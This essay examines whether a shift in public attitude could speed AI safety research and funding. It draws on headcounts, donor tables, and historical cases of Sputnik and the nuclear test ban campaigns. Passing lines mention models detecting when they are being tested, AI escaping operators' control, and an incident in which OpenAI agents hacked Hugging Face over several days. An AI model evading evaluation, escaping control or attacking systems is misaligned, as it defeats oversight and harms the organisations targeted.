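# How a shift in public attitude could change the pace of AI safety work, and what past mobilisations suggest

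## AI safety work and the ways public attitude can affect it

AI safety work covers research, testing, standards and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. These harms include biological weapons designed with an AI system's help, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control. Most of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build.

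Few people work on AI safety, and a small circle of wealthy donors pays for much of the work done outside AI companies. The general public has so far had little influence on the size of the workforce or its funding. History offers some evidence on whether that could change and whether the work would then go faster. Alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, radioactive fallout and the ozone layer came before large changes in research money or law. The outcome also depends on the several steps between someone giving an opinion to a pollster and a laboratory receiving money.

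### The field and its size

A frontier model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data rather than line-by-line programming, so even its developers have to find out by experiment what it does. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, to which about 100 experts contributed, describes an "evaluation gap" in this testing. Benchmark scores alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Testing is also difficult because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the report's chair.

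Some technical safety researchers work on interpretability, which means looking inside a model for the computations behind its answers. Others work on alignment, which means trying to give a system the goals its developers intend. Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. People on the non-technical side of the field draft laws and standards, and study international agreements and lobby for them.

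Companies, universities, non-profits and governments all employ people to work on AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams, and universities house groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Among the non-profits, METR evaluates frontier models and Redwood Research works on control. Britain has set up the AI Security Institute, the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union the European AI Office.

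Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 400 in 2022. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts it at about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other work. He listed the organisations he could find, 70 technical and 49 other, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the size of each after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He also estimated that technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, but this figure is less reliable than the totals because his model gives every organisation its present staff in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, and McAleese conceded that this method inflates the figures for early years. His second list of organisations was also longer than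 his first, so some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 may come from better searching.

Readers found both omissions and overcounting in the list. It misses academics who do safety research under another name, company staff who spend part of their week on it, and probably many people in Chinese institutes. One reader noticed that McAleese had always revised past years' figures upward, and inferred that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. But a researcher at one listed institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 workers counted there belonged on the list.

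A newer headcount covers only the companies. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies objected that the estimate was too low but declined to provide a better one. McAleese had put the number of technical safety researchers at those three at 85. Much of the gap comes from Glass.ai's definition, which included anyone who makes AI products safe or trustworthy, even temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Even by that broad definition, safety staff make up only a little over 3 per cent of the workforce.

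Counting published papers includes academics, whom a list of organisations leaves out. Three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. In a 2026 count, a language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety of frontier systems, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class.

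| Year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The yearly number of papers rose more than a hundredfold, though from a base of nine. Their share of all accepted papers rose about 25-fold, which is the fairer measure because the conferences themselves grew so much. The frontier safety class is broad, and its boundary with neighbouring subjects is fuzzy. It includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only nine on control. The count omits workshop papers, preprints and reports, where much safety research appears.

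Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers outside the group that McAleese counted, as he had suspected it would. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The steepest rise, from 101 papers to 370, came in 2024, the second year after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Public attention may have contributed, but the release also gave researchers a new kind of system to study and gave employers a reason to hire them, and counting papers cannot separate these effects.

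Money has grown quickly as well. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and the training of newcomers, with more than $1 billion in prospect for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) sets this beside other donors' giving. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, works from public grant lists, so its figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 differs from the donor's own. The six largest funders on its list are these:

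| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |

Funding from the 13 funders on the list totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of that money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its safety grants by 1 November. The totals exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, as well as most government money, some of which reaches researchers through shared schemes such as the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute, a fund of over £27 million that companies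 and charities also contribute to.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money on Manifund's list. Its stated reasons for speeding up are expert forecasts that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and the need to prepare the field for a possible wave of new philanthropy; it doesn't cite public opinion. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. The field's recent growth is therefore poor evidence that public attitude drives it, though public attitude could still add to it.

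### Attitude, salience and mobilisation

Talk of "public opinion" conflates three things that can change separately. Public attitude is the view of an issue that people report in surveys. Salience is how important the issue is to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Mobilisation is organised action by many people, such as protest, petition, boycott, lobbying or bloc voting.

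Gun law in the United States shows that most people can support a measure without treating it as a priority. For years, large majorities of Americans, including gun owners, have told pollsters they favour background checks on every gun buyer. Yet very few name guns when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, except in the weeks after a mass shooting. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, a bill to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Its opponents were fewer than its supporters, but they were organised and many of them voted on the issue. Their letters and the likelihood of primary challengers gave senators reason to hesitate despite the polls.

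A survey in which most people call AI dangerous does not by itself give politicians much to fear. Mobilisation might, and some has begun. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favouring AI safety became a major funding force in the 2026 American midterm campaign. Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee on the other side, started with more than $100 million but took in no new donations in the latest quarter. However, a political committee can raise a fortune from a few rich people, so its funds are weak evidence of how many voters care.

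People also misjudge one another's views. In pluralistic ignorance, most people hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do. Psychologists often give the example of drinking at American universities, where many students are uneasy about how much goes on but keep quiet because they think everyone else is comfortable with it, and their silence reinforces the mistake. If worry about AI followed this pattern, behaviour could shift without anyone changing their mind, once people learned what their neighbours already think. A well-publicised poll or a large demonstration can show them this at little expense. It would also mean that legislators who take silence for indifference may underestimate the support they would have if they acted.

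### Four routes from attitude to safety work

The most obvious way public attitude can affect AI safety work is through funding. Legislators approve funding when they expect voters to support it, or at least not to punish them for it. Wealthy members of the public who start to worry can donate without persuading anyone else. Companies will spend more on safety if customers or staff insist. But someone then has to find projects worth funding, and the field is short of people who can, so extra money can go unspent for some time. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same organisation, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, and a tiny number of advisers able to vet the proposals.

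Public attitude also affects who wants to do the work. A job in AI safety becomes more attractive to graduates once their parents and professors have heard of the problem and take it seriously, and engineers at AI companies may start to get awkward questions from friends and family. The likely first effect is more applicants, but the field already turns most of its applicants away. Many of the research fellowships through which newcomers enter accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and the fellowships should still produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Organisations struggle to find senior researchers to supervise these recruits and experienced managers to run growing offices. A change of attitude would therefore do more good among people in mid-career, who can lead a team from the start, than among students, although people in mid-career also have the most to lose by moving.

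Regulation creates demand for safety work that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. If a law requires companies to test their models or submit to outside audits, they must hire people to do it. One example is the Great American AI Act, a draft US bill of June 2026. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill would have CAISI license independent auditors, require frontier developers to undergo regular audits, and give CAISI a budget of $100 million a year. It would also set aside state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which divided supporters of federal rules. House Democrats signalled that they would oppose the bill, partly to deny Republicans a success before an election, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical as well. Voters' concern may lead legislators to propose a bill, but it resolves few of the disagreements over its contents.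 Even a good law can draw people away from the research it is meant to help, since the first auditors would have to come from the same small pool of experts.

Slower AI development would give existing safety researchers more time, though it would not add to their number. If frontier AI advanced at half the speed, they would have twice as long before systems of a given ability arrived. The case for slowing down is that safety work is not keeping pace. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks. Public pressure could slow development through a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed temporary halt, or less directly through licensing delays and companies' fear for their reputations. Even Anthropic, which builds frontier models, called in June 2026 for the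 world to have an option to slow or temporarily pause development. One standing objection is displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to another form or place instead of shrinking. A halt in one country might only hand the lead to developers in another. The other is that some safety research needs the newest models, so halting their development would delay part of that research too.

### How alarm rises and fades

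Public attitudes to a technology can change slowly for years and then shift within a week. Political scientists call the cause of such a shift a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The kind that people in AI safety discuss most is a warning shot, an AI failure serious enough to alarm people but not catastrophic. A possible example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether it counts as one depends on how many people it alarmed and for how long.

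The economist Anthony Downs thought that alarm of this kind has a natural life span. In Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, he argued that public perception of most domestic "crises" owes less to real conditions than to a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. The environment was his example, soon after the first Earth Day had made it a national cause. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

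1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists, and experts and campaigners know about it, but the public does not.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Some crisis brings the problem to everyone's notice, along with a belief that something can be done.
3. *Realising the cost.* People learn what a solution would require of them, and support softens.
4. *Gradual decline.* Intense interest drains away.
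5. *Post-problem.* The issue lives on with less attention than at its height and occasional revivals.

If Downs was right, a campaign to change public attitude creates a brief opening, and its effect depends on how much gets done before the opening closes. But he was vague about whether governments act before or after the public discovers the cost. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, saw that this timing matters a great deal. An agency founded in the enthusiastic stage has a budget, staff and clients, and it does not dissolve when the public loses interest.

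Peters and Hogwood studied how public concern affects the American federal government by coding 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two-thirds of the activity on the environment fell in the 1970s, and none came before the 1960s. The peaks arrived when public concern was at its highest or just afterwards, which fits the idea that governments respond to it. Activity then declined, but often not to its earlier level. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s, including defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. That figure somewhat overstates the pattern because it excludes housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but was no busier afterwards than before. A new organisation is also only a rough sign of a new policy, as Peters and Hogwood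 admit, since governments can move offices about without changing what they do. Still, the evidence suggests that a short burst of alarm can have a lasting effect if it produces an institution before it passes.

A more recent idea from the AI field is the "risk awareness moment". Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed the term in 2023 for the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies may need only their leaders to be worried, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public to be worried too. Guest preferred his term to "warning shot" because it leaves the cause open (it could be a book or an accident) and because concern might build gradually.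 He introduced it in a quick blog post, with historical examples he had not checked, so it is best treated as a way of framing the problem. It also fits poorly with Downs's account, in which the public may cross such a threshold and then cross back a year or two later.

Guest did not think awareness was enough, for three reasons. First, adequate measures may be too hard to put in place in time, however much people want them. Second, people who see how dangerous advanced AI could be may also see how much good it could do, and decide that the risk is worth taking. Someone who hopes that AI will greatly extend human life, for example, has a selfish reason to hurry. Third, some measures need rivals to cooperate. The United States and China might both prefer that everyone train new models more cautiously, but still not do so because each fears that the other would cheat.

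The events most likely to frighten a whole country, such as a disaster caused by AI or a startlingly powerful system, may happen only when AI is already close to being able to cause a far worse catastrophe. In that case, the public would be most willing to act when very little time was left.

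## Sputnik and American research spending, 1957 to 1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had founded two research agencies and passed a law to pay for more science education. Polls from the time offer little evidence that a frightened public forced the government to act, as the popular account claims. Most of the alarm was in Washington, and most of the money that followed went to military research.

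### From the launch to the new agencies

American officials worried more about the rocket that launched Sputnik than about the satellite itself, a harmless metal ball with a radio transmitter. Soviet engineers had tested the same model, the R-7, as a long-range missile in August, and a rocket that could lift a satellite into orbit might also carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. In November the Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog aboard. The first American attempt failed in December, when the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. The Army put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

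A week later the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA), whose first job was to run the military's space projects. On 29 July President Eisenhower signed the act that created NASA, a civilian space agency. It opened on 1 October with about 8,000 staff, nearly all inherited from an older federal aircraft research agency.

The National Defense Education Act became law on 2 September. It offered loans to students and fellowships to graduates, and helped schools teach science, mathematics and foreign languages. In its first year, according to the National Science Foundation's *Reappraisal and Reorganization* (1959), it distributed $30.5 million for student loans among 1,201 colleges and universities. It also paid for 1,000 graduate fellowships, fewer than half of them in biology, physical science or mathematics.

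### The money and the doctorates

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress had created in 1950 to support basic research, gained proportionally more than most. The table compares the NSF's budget, taken from its own records, with total federal research and development (R&D), taken from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*.

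| Fiscal year | NSF | All federal R&D | Basic research within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $16m | $2.99bn | $206m |
| 1957 | $39m | $3.93bn | $262m |
| 1958 | $50m | $4.57bn | $335m |
| 1959 | $133m | $6.69bn | $466m |
| 1960 | $159m | $7.55bn | $590m |
| 1961 | $175m | $9.06bn | $815m |

Fiscal year 1958 began in July 1957, three months before Sputnik's launch, so the first full budget after the launch was for fiscal year 1959. NSF funding rose by 168 per cent that year and total federal R&D funding by 46 per cent. The Science Coalition's *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline from a group that lobbies for research universities, credits Sputnik with a doubling of federal R&D funding in four years and a tripling of basic research funding. The table supports both figures.

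Spending was already climbing steeply before Sputnik. The NSF's budget tripled between 1955 and 1957, then more than tripled again between 1957 and 1959. Federal R&D grew by 70 per cent in the two years after fiscal 1957, and by either 55 or 92 per cent in the two years before, depending on which of two official series is used for 1955. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore overstates Sputnik's effect. The best evidence that it had an effect of its own is the jump in 1959, which followed a year of slower growth. George Mazuzan, the NSF's historian, wrote that the agency's appropriation had levelled off at $40 million before the launch. In *The National Science Foundation*, he also described the response to Sputnik as a push along a course that the agency had already recommended.

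The number of trained scientists grew much later than the funding did. American universities awarded 5,751 doctorates in science and engineering in 1958 and 6,872 in 1961, a rise of 19 per cent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. doctorate awards*. The number did not double until 1966, and it reached 19,904 in 1971. Someone who started a doctorate on one of the new fellowships in 1959 would typically have finished in the mid-1960s, and in the meantime a surge of money can simply bid up the pay of existing scientists.

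Even the later growth was only partly due to Sputnik. The baby boom filled the universities, and during part of the Vietnam War graduate students could defer military service. The National Science Foundation's *US Doctorates in the 20th Century* lists both these deferments and the new fellowships as causes. By the 1970s officials feared that there were too many doctorates and cut back some of the programmes.

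### How frightened the public was

NASA's history, *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, compares Sputnik's effect on American opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. The United States Information Agency reported "near-hysteria" less than two weeks after the launch, according to a NASA volume on NASA's origins, but that report was based on an informal analysis.

Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed the surveys and found little sign of panic. He presented the evidence at a seminar in October 1958, the minutes of which are in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), and published his argument in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960. When Gallup polled people in Washington and Chicago, only half called the satellite a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65 per cent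 thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent thought America had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level.

Many people also knew little about earth satellites. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of them. In Baltimore, about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what one was, and that share barely changed after the launch despite enormous press coverage. Two months after the launch, an estimated 4 per cent of the population had seen Sputnik 1 or Sputnik 2.

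Some of these polls covered only a city or two or a single state, and most of the answers concerned the first Sputnik, so the polls may miss worry that built up after the second one and the failed American launch in December. Nearly half of the Opinion Research Corporation's sample thought the country was behind. Samuel Lubell, a journalist known for interviewing voters on their doorsteps, sensed that people in New Jersey who acted unconcerned had misgivings. Still, surveys by different organisations in different places found that most people were calm, while the accounts of mass panic are based mainly on impressions.

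Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred among officials in Washington rather than the general public. These officials judged the public mood by the newspapers, whose coverage varied widely. *The New York Times* gave the launch a headline three rows deep, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on its third page. Michael thought most Americans' reaction was closer to the *Sentinel*'s. Legislators can evidently overestimate public alarm as well as underestimate it, and in 1957 their mistaken belief helped release the money. Sputnik is therefore weak evidence of what a real shift in public attitude can do.

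### Politicians with plans in the drawer

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was already thinking about the 1960 presidential election. The historian Roger Launius pointed out in SpaceNews that Johnson attacked the Eisenhower administration in a speech on 18 October, one day after a Democratic strategist had written to him. Johnson then held months of televised and widely reported hearings on the state of American missiles and satellites. Launius doubted that the launch had shocked the public and thought that politicians had used it to their advantage.

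Eisenhower was much less troubled than his critics. He wanted to send reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union, and no country had protested when Sputnik crossed its territory. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, telling him four days after the launch that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn" by establishing free passage in space. But Eisenhower could not easily explain this in public, and his calm looked like complacency.

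The education act shows most clearly how people used Sputnik. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the previous three Congresses, but they all died in the House, where members distrusted federal involvement in schools. On the day Sputnik first orbited, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, reminded his chairman, Lister Hill, of this history in a memo, according to a Senate history page reproduced by STS Infrastructures. McClure's idea was to promote an education bill as a defence measure. Hill and his House counterpart, Carl Elliott, renamed their bill accordingly, the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes.

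Elliott was holding hearings on education in South Dakota when he heard about the satellite. "This is our chance to do something," he said, as a colleague recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. Congress justified the spending in the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* by citing a "present emergency". The emergency got the bill passed, but its supporters had wanted federal money for education for years.

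Scientists had plans ready too. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, proposed a science foundation with a budget of $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth. When Congress created the NSF, it provided only $3.5 million for the agency's first full year. The NSF's budget passed Bush's second figure only after Sputnik, and by then inflation had reduced the value of that sum. In June 1957 the NSF had told the budget office that university laboratories were deteriorating and that the government should cautiously help to pay for new ones. It was also already running summer courses for science teachers in all but five states, mostly because Congress had insisted. After the launch Congress could expand this programme rather than create a new one, and the NSF's education budget rose from $19 million in fiscal 1958 to $61 million in 1959.

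Eisenhower also gave scientists a place in the White House by appointing the first presidential science adviser and an advisory committee of eminent scientists. Congress formed permanent committees on space and science with their own trained staff.

### Why Congress paid so quickly

Americans saw the problem as falling behind the Soviet Union, so spending money on research was an obvious remedy. The Soviets had launched a satellite before the United States, and anyone with a shortwave radio could hear its signal. PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America* includes the memories of a student who picked it up before the first weekend was over. Members of Congress could tell that the Soviets were ahead, and would know when America had caught up, without understanding orbital mechanics.

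Existing agencies could also put the money to use. The NSF had a working system for judging proposals and more good ones than it could fund, and NASA began with existing laboratories and engineers. AI safety had nothing comparable in 2026 and was short of people to vet proposals.

Hardly anyone stood to lose from the spending, either. Aircraft and electronics companies won contracts, and universities gained buildings and students. No industry had to stop selling a product or pay for a cleaner way to make it. Opponents disliked federal influence over schools or wanted a balanced budget, but many softened their opposition when the spending was described as "defense". A growing economy also made the cost easier to bear. The National Academies list economic growth, along with the Cold War, Sputnik, and public concern over cancer and heart disease, among the causes of the fivefold rise, after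 inflation, in federal support for academic research between 1958 and 1968.

In Downs's cycle, support weakens when people discover what the solution will cost them. The cost of responding to Sputnik was spread over all taxpayers. The alarm was brief, and as early as 1959 the NSF complained that the feeling of crisis had waned and that far too many people were slipping back into complacency. Spending still kept rising. By then NASA and ARPA had staff, contractors and congressional allies, which fits the pattern Peters and Hogwood found. Federal R&D did not reach its highest share of GDP, 1.8 per cent, until 1965, according to the American Institute of Physics.

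### Faster missiles

Military programmes received about four-fifths of the increase in federal R&D spending between fiscal 1957 and 1959, according to the National Science Foundation's *Federal funding for R&D for national defense and civilian functions*. About 85 per cent of the increase went to development, the design and testing of hardware, and only 7 per cent to basic research. The civilian share grew later, as NASA expanded, and reached half of the total in 1965.

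Those totals do not separate missiles from other weapons, but the effect on missiles is clear. The Navy brought forward Polaris, a nuclear missile fired from submarines, and the first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960. John F. Kennedy won the presidency that same month. According to spiked's *Sputnik* (2007), he used the satellite during his campaign to support charges that Eisenhower had let the Soviets open up a lead in long-range missiles. No such lead existed, and by late 1961 American intelligence had established that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States. Kennedy's administration still continued a very large build-up.

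The response depended on what people feared. Americans who worried about Sputnik were afraid of falling behind, and the natural response to that fear is to go faster. Fear of nuclear weapons themselves led instead to test ban talks with Moscow, which opened in October 1958. A public alarmed about AI could likewise demand more caution or more speed, depending on whether it was more afraid of the systems or of another country getting them first.

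So far, people have mostly used the phrase "Sputnik moment" in AI to express a fear of falling behind. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it in January 2025 to describe R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that rivalled leading American systems at an apparently much lower cost. The next day, President Trump called DeepSeek's progress a wake-up call for American industry. Some people worried about AI risk also cite Sputnik as proof that a warning shot can make institutions act, although in 1957 institutions responded by joining a race.

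A race can still lead a government to fund some safety work, much as Sputnik led the United States to fund language teaching. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which promised to remove regulations that slowed AI development. It also recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability and control, with help from the NSF and CAISI, but set no budget for it.

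## Public campaigns against nuclear testing and the arms race, 1954 to 1987

Public pressure during the Cold War sometimes called for restraint rather than speed. From 1954 to 1963, and again in the early 1980s, large movements asked the United States and the Soviet Union to restrain their nuclear weapons, and each time a treaty eventually followed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests in the open air, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movements deserve. After the 1963 treaty, the two countries moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

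### Fallout and the first campaigns

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The testers had expected a yield of 8 megatons but got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Radioactive dust from the explosion, called fallout, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 men aboard fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Women in the Suginami district of Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by the following summer it had more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of Japan's population.

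Americans soon had their own reasons to worry, as radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and fallout turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that they harmed health, although its own studies raised doubts. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists called for a test ban.

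The most important American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. It announced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent people. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and one of SANE's founders, wrote the text, which called on all countries to stop testing immediately. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, the advertisement described a test ban as a place to begin on arms control. SANE's choice to approach arms control through fallout had consequences after 1963.

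### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

People could not see or smell fallout, so at first they had to take its dangers on trust. Scientists worried most about strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Cows ate it with their grass and passed it on in their milk. Because it chemically resembles calcium, growing children built it into their bones and teeth. It kept emitting radiation close to the bone marrow, which raised fears of bone cancer and leukaemia.

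In December 1958 a committee of scientists and other citizens in St Louis began asking parents to send in the milk teeth their children shed, because nobody could take bone samples from large numbers of healthy children. The crown of a milk tooth forms before birth and in the first months afterwards, so a tooth that fell out in 1960 recorded the strontium-90 in the mother's and baby's diet in about 1953. A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure, so chemists sorted the teeth by date of birth, dissolved them in batches and counted the radioactivity in each batch.

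The tooth survey's first results, published in 1961, showed strontium-90 levels rising with each birth year. The committee collected about 300,000 teeth in all, and those of children born around 1963 contained roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 as those of children born before large-scale testing. These figures measured exposure and could not show that any particular child had become ill. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The survey's first results came too late to influence the 1958 moratorium but in time for the debate over the treaty.

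### What Americans told pollsters

*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) examined 42 national polls and 18 state ones and found that most Americans wanted to continue testing as long as the Soviets might, and that most also wanted a treaty under which both sides would stop. Histories of the movement give a different impression, that fear of fallout turned the public against testing. The table gives some of Graham's figures, with the questions paraphrased, and a 1959 figure from *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of American attitudes to the bomb.

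| Date | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the United States go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% |
| 1955 to early 1956 | Should American tests continue? | 80–84% |
| 1955 to early 1956 | Should tests stop, at least if the Soviets also agree to stop? | 65% |
| 1957 | Is fallout a danger? | 52% |
| Late 1959 | Should the moratorium continue? | 77% |
| September 1961 (Minnesota only) | Should the United States resume testing, now that the Soviets have? | 89% |

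The 65 per cent combines answers to two linked questions. About 15 per cent of people thought the United States should stop its tests regardless. Another 50 per cent rejected that but favoured an agreement that included the Soviet Union.

The share of Americans who could say something accurate about fallout rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, the largest gain in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear issue. But when pollsters asked people why they opposed testing or supported a ban, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public mentioned fallout. In 1958 many people, though fewer than half, saw it as a threat to future generations, and in 1961 about 61 per cent thought there was not yet enough radiation in the air to be dangerous. When pollsters asked people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, only 1 to 5 per cent named nuclear testing.

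Campaigners therefore often argued for the less popular part of what the public wanted. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs, but did not make clear that the Soviets would have to stop too. President Eisenhower attacked the plan as one-sided and won easily. Graham concluded that Stevenson had set back the effort to end testing.

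He also argued that the later moratorium never had solid public support, but 77 per cent wanted to continue it in 1959, which suggests otherwise. The Soviets were keeping to it at the time, and many people may have seen it as the kind of two-sided bargain they had favoured all along.

### The moratorium and its collapse

In the two years after Castle Bravo, the Eisenhower administration responded to public alarm mainly with public relations. It held news conferences, showed a film of a hydrogen bomb test on prime-time television and appointed an adviser on disarmament, but still refused to negotiate a ban. This response is Graham's best evidence that concern over fallout was not enough.

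Private records show that world opinion worried the Eisenhower administration. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Dulles feared losing allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain. Two scholars whom Graham cites concluded that foreign opinion did more than American opinion to change the State Department's position.

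By then other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had announced in March 1958 that it was halting its own tests, and the US government did not want to look like the obstacle. The science advisers Eisenhower had brought into the White House after Sputnik told him that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all kinds of nuclear weapon. Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and a fierce supporter of testing, stepped down in mid-1958.

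That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to 1 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to 5 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. The three nuclear powers, now including Britain, hurried through their last tests, and the United States exploded 77 devices in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before. The moratorium began at the end of October, along with talks on a permanent ban.

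The talks ran into trouble because an underground explosion and a small earthquake look much alike on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. New Air Force data suggested that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than the Geneva experts had supposed, so the Americans asked for more safeguards. The Soviets rightly disputed the numbers, but the Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the error for years. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The Americans came down from about 20 a year to possibly five or six, while the Soviets offered two or three at most. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

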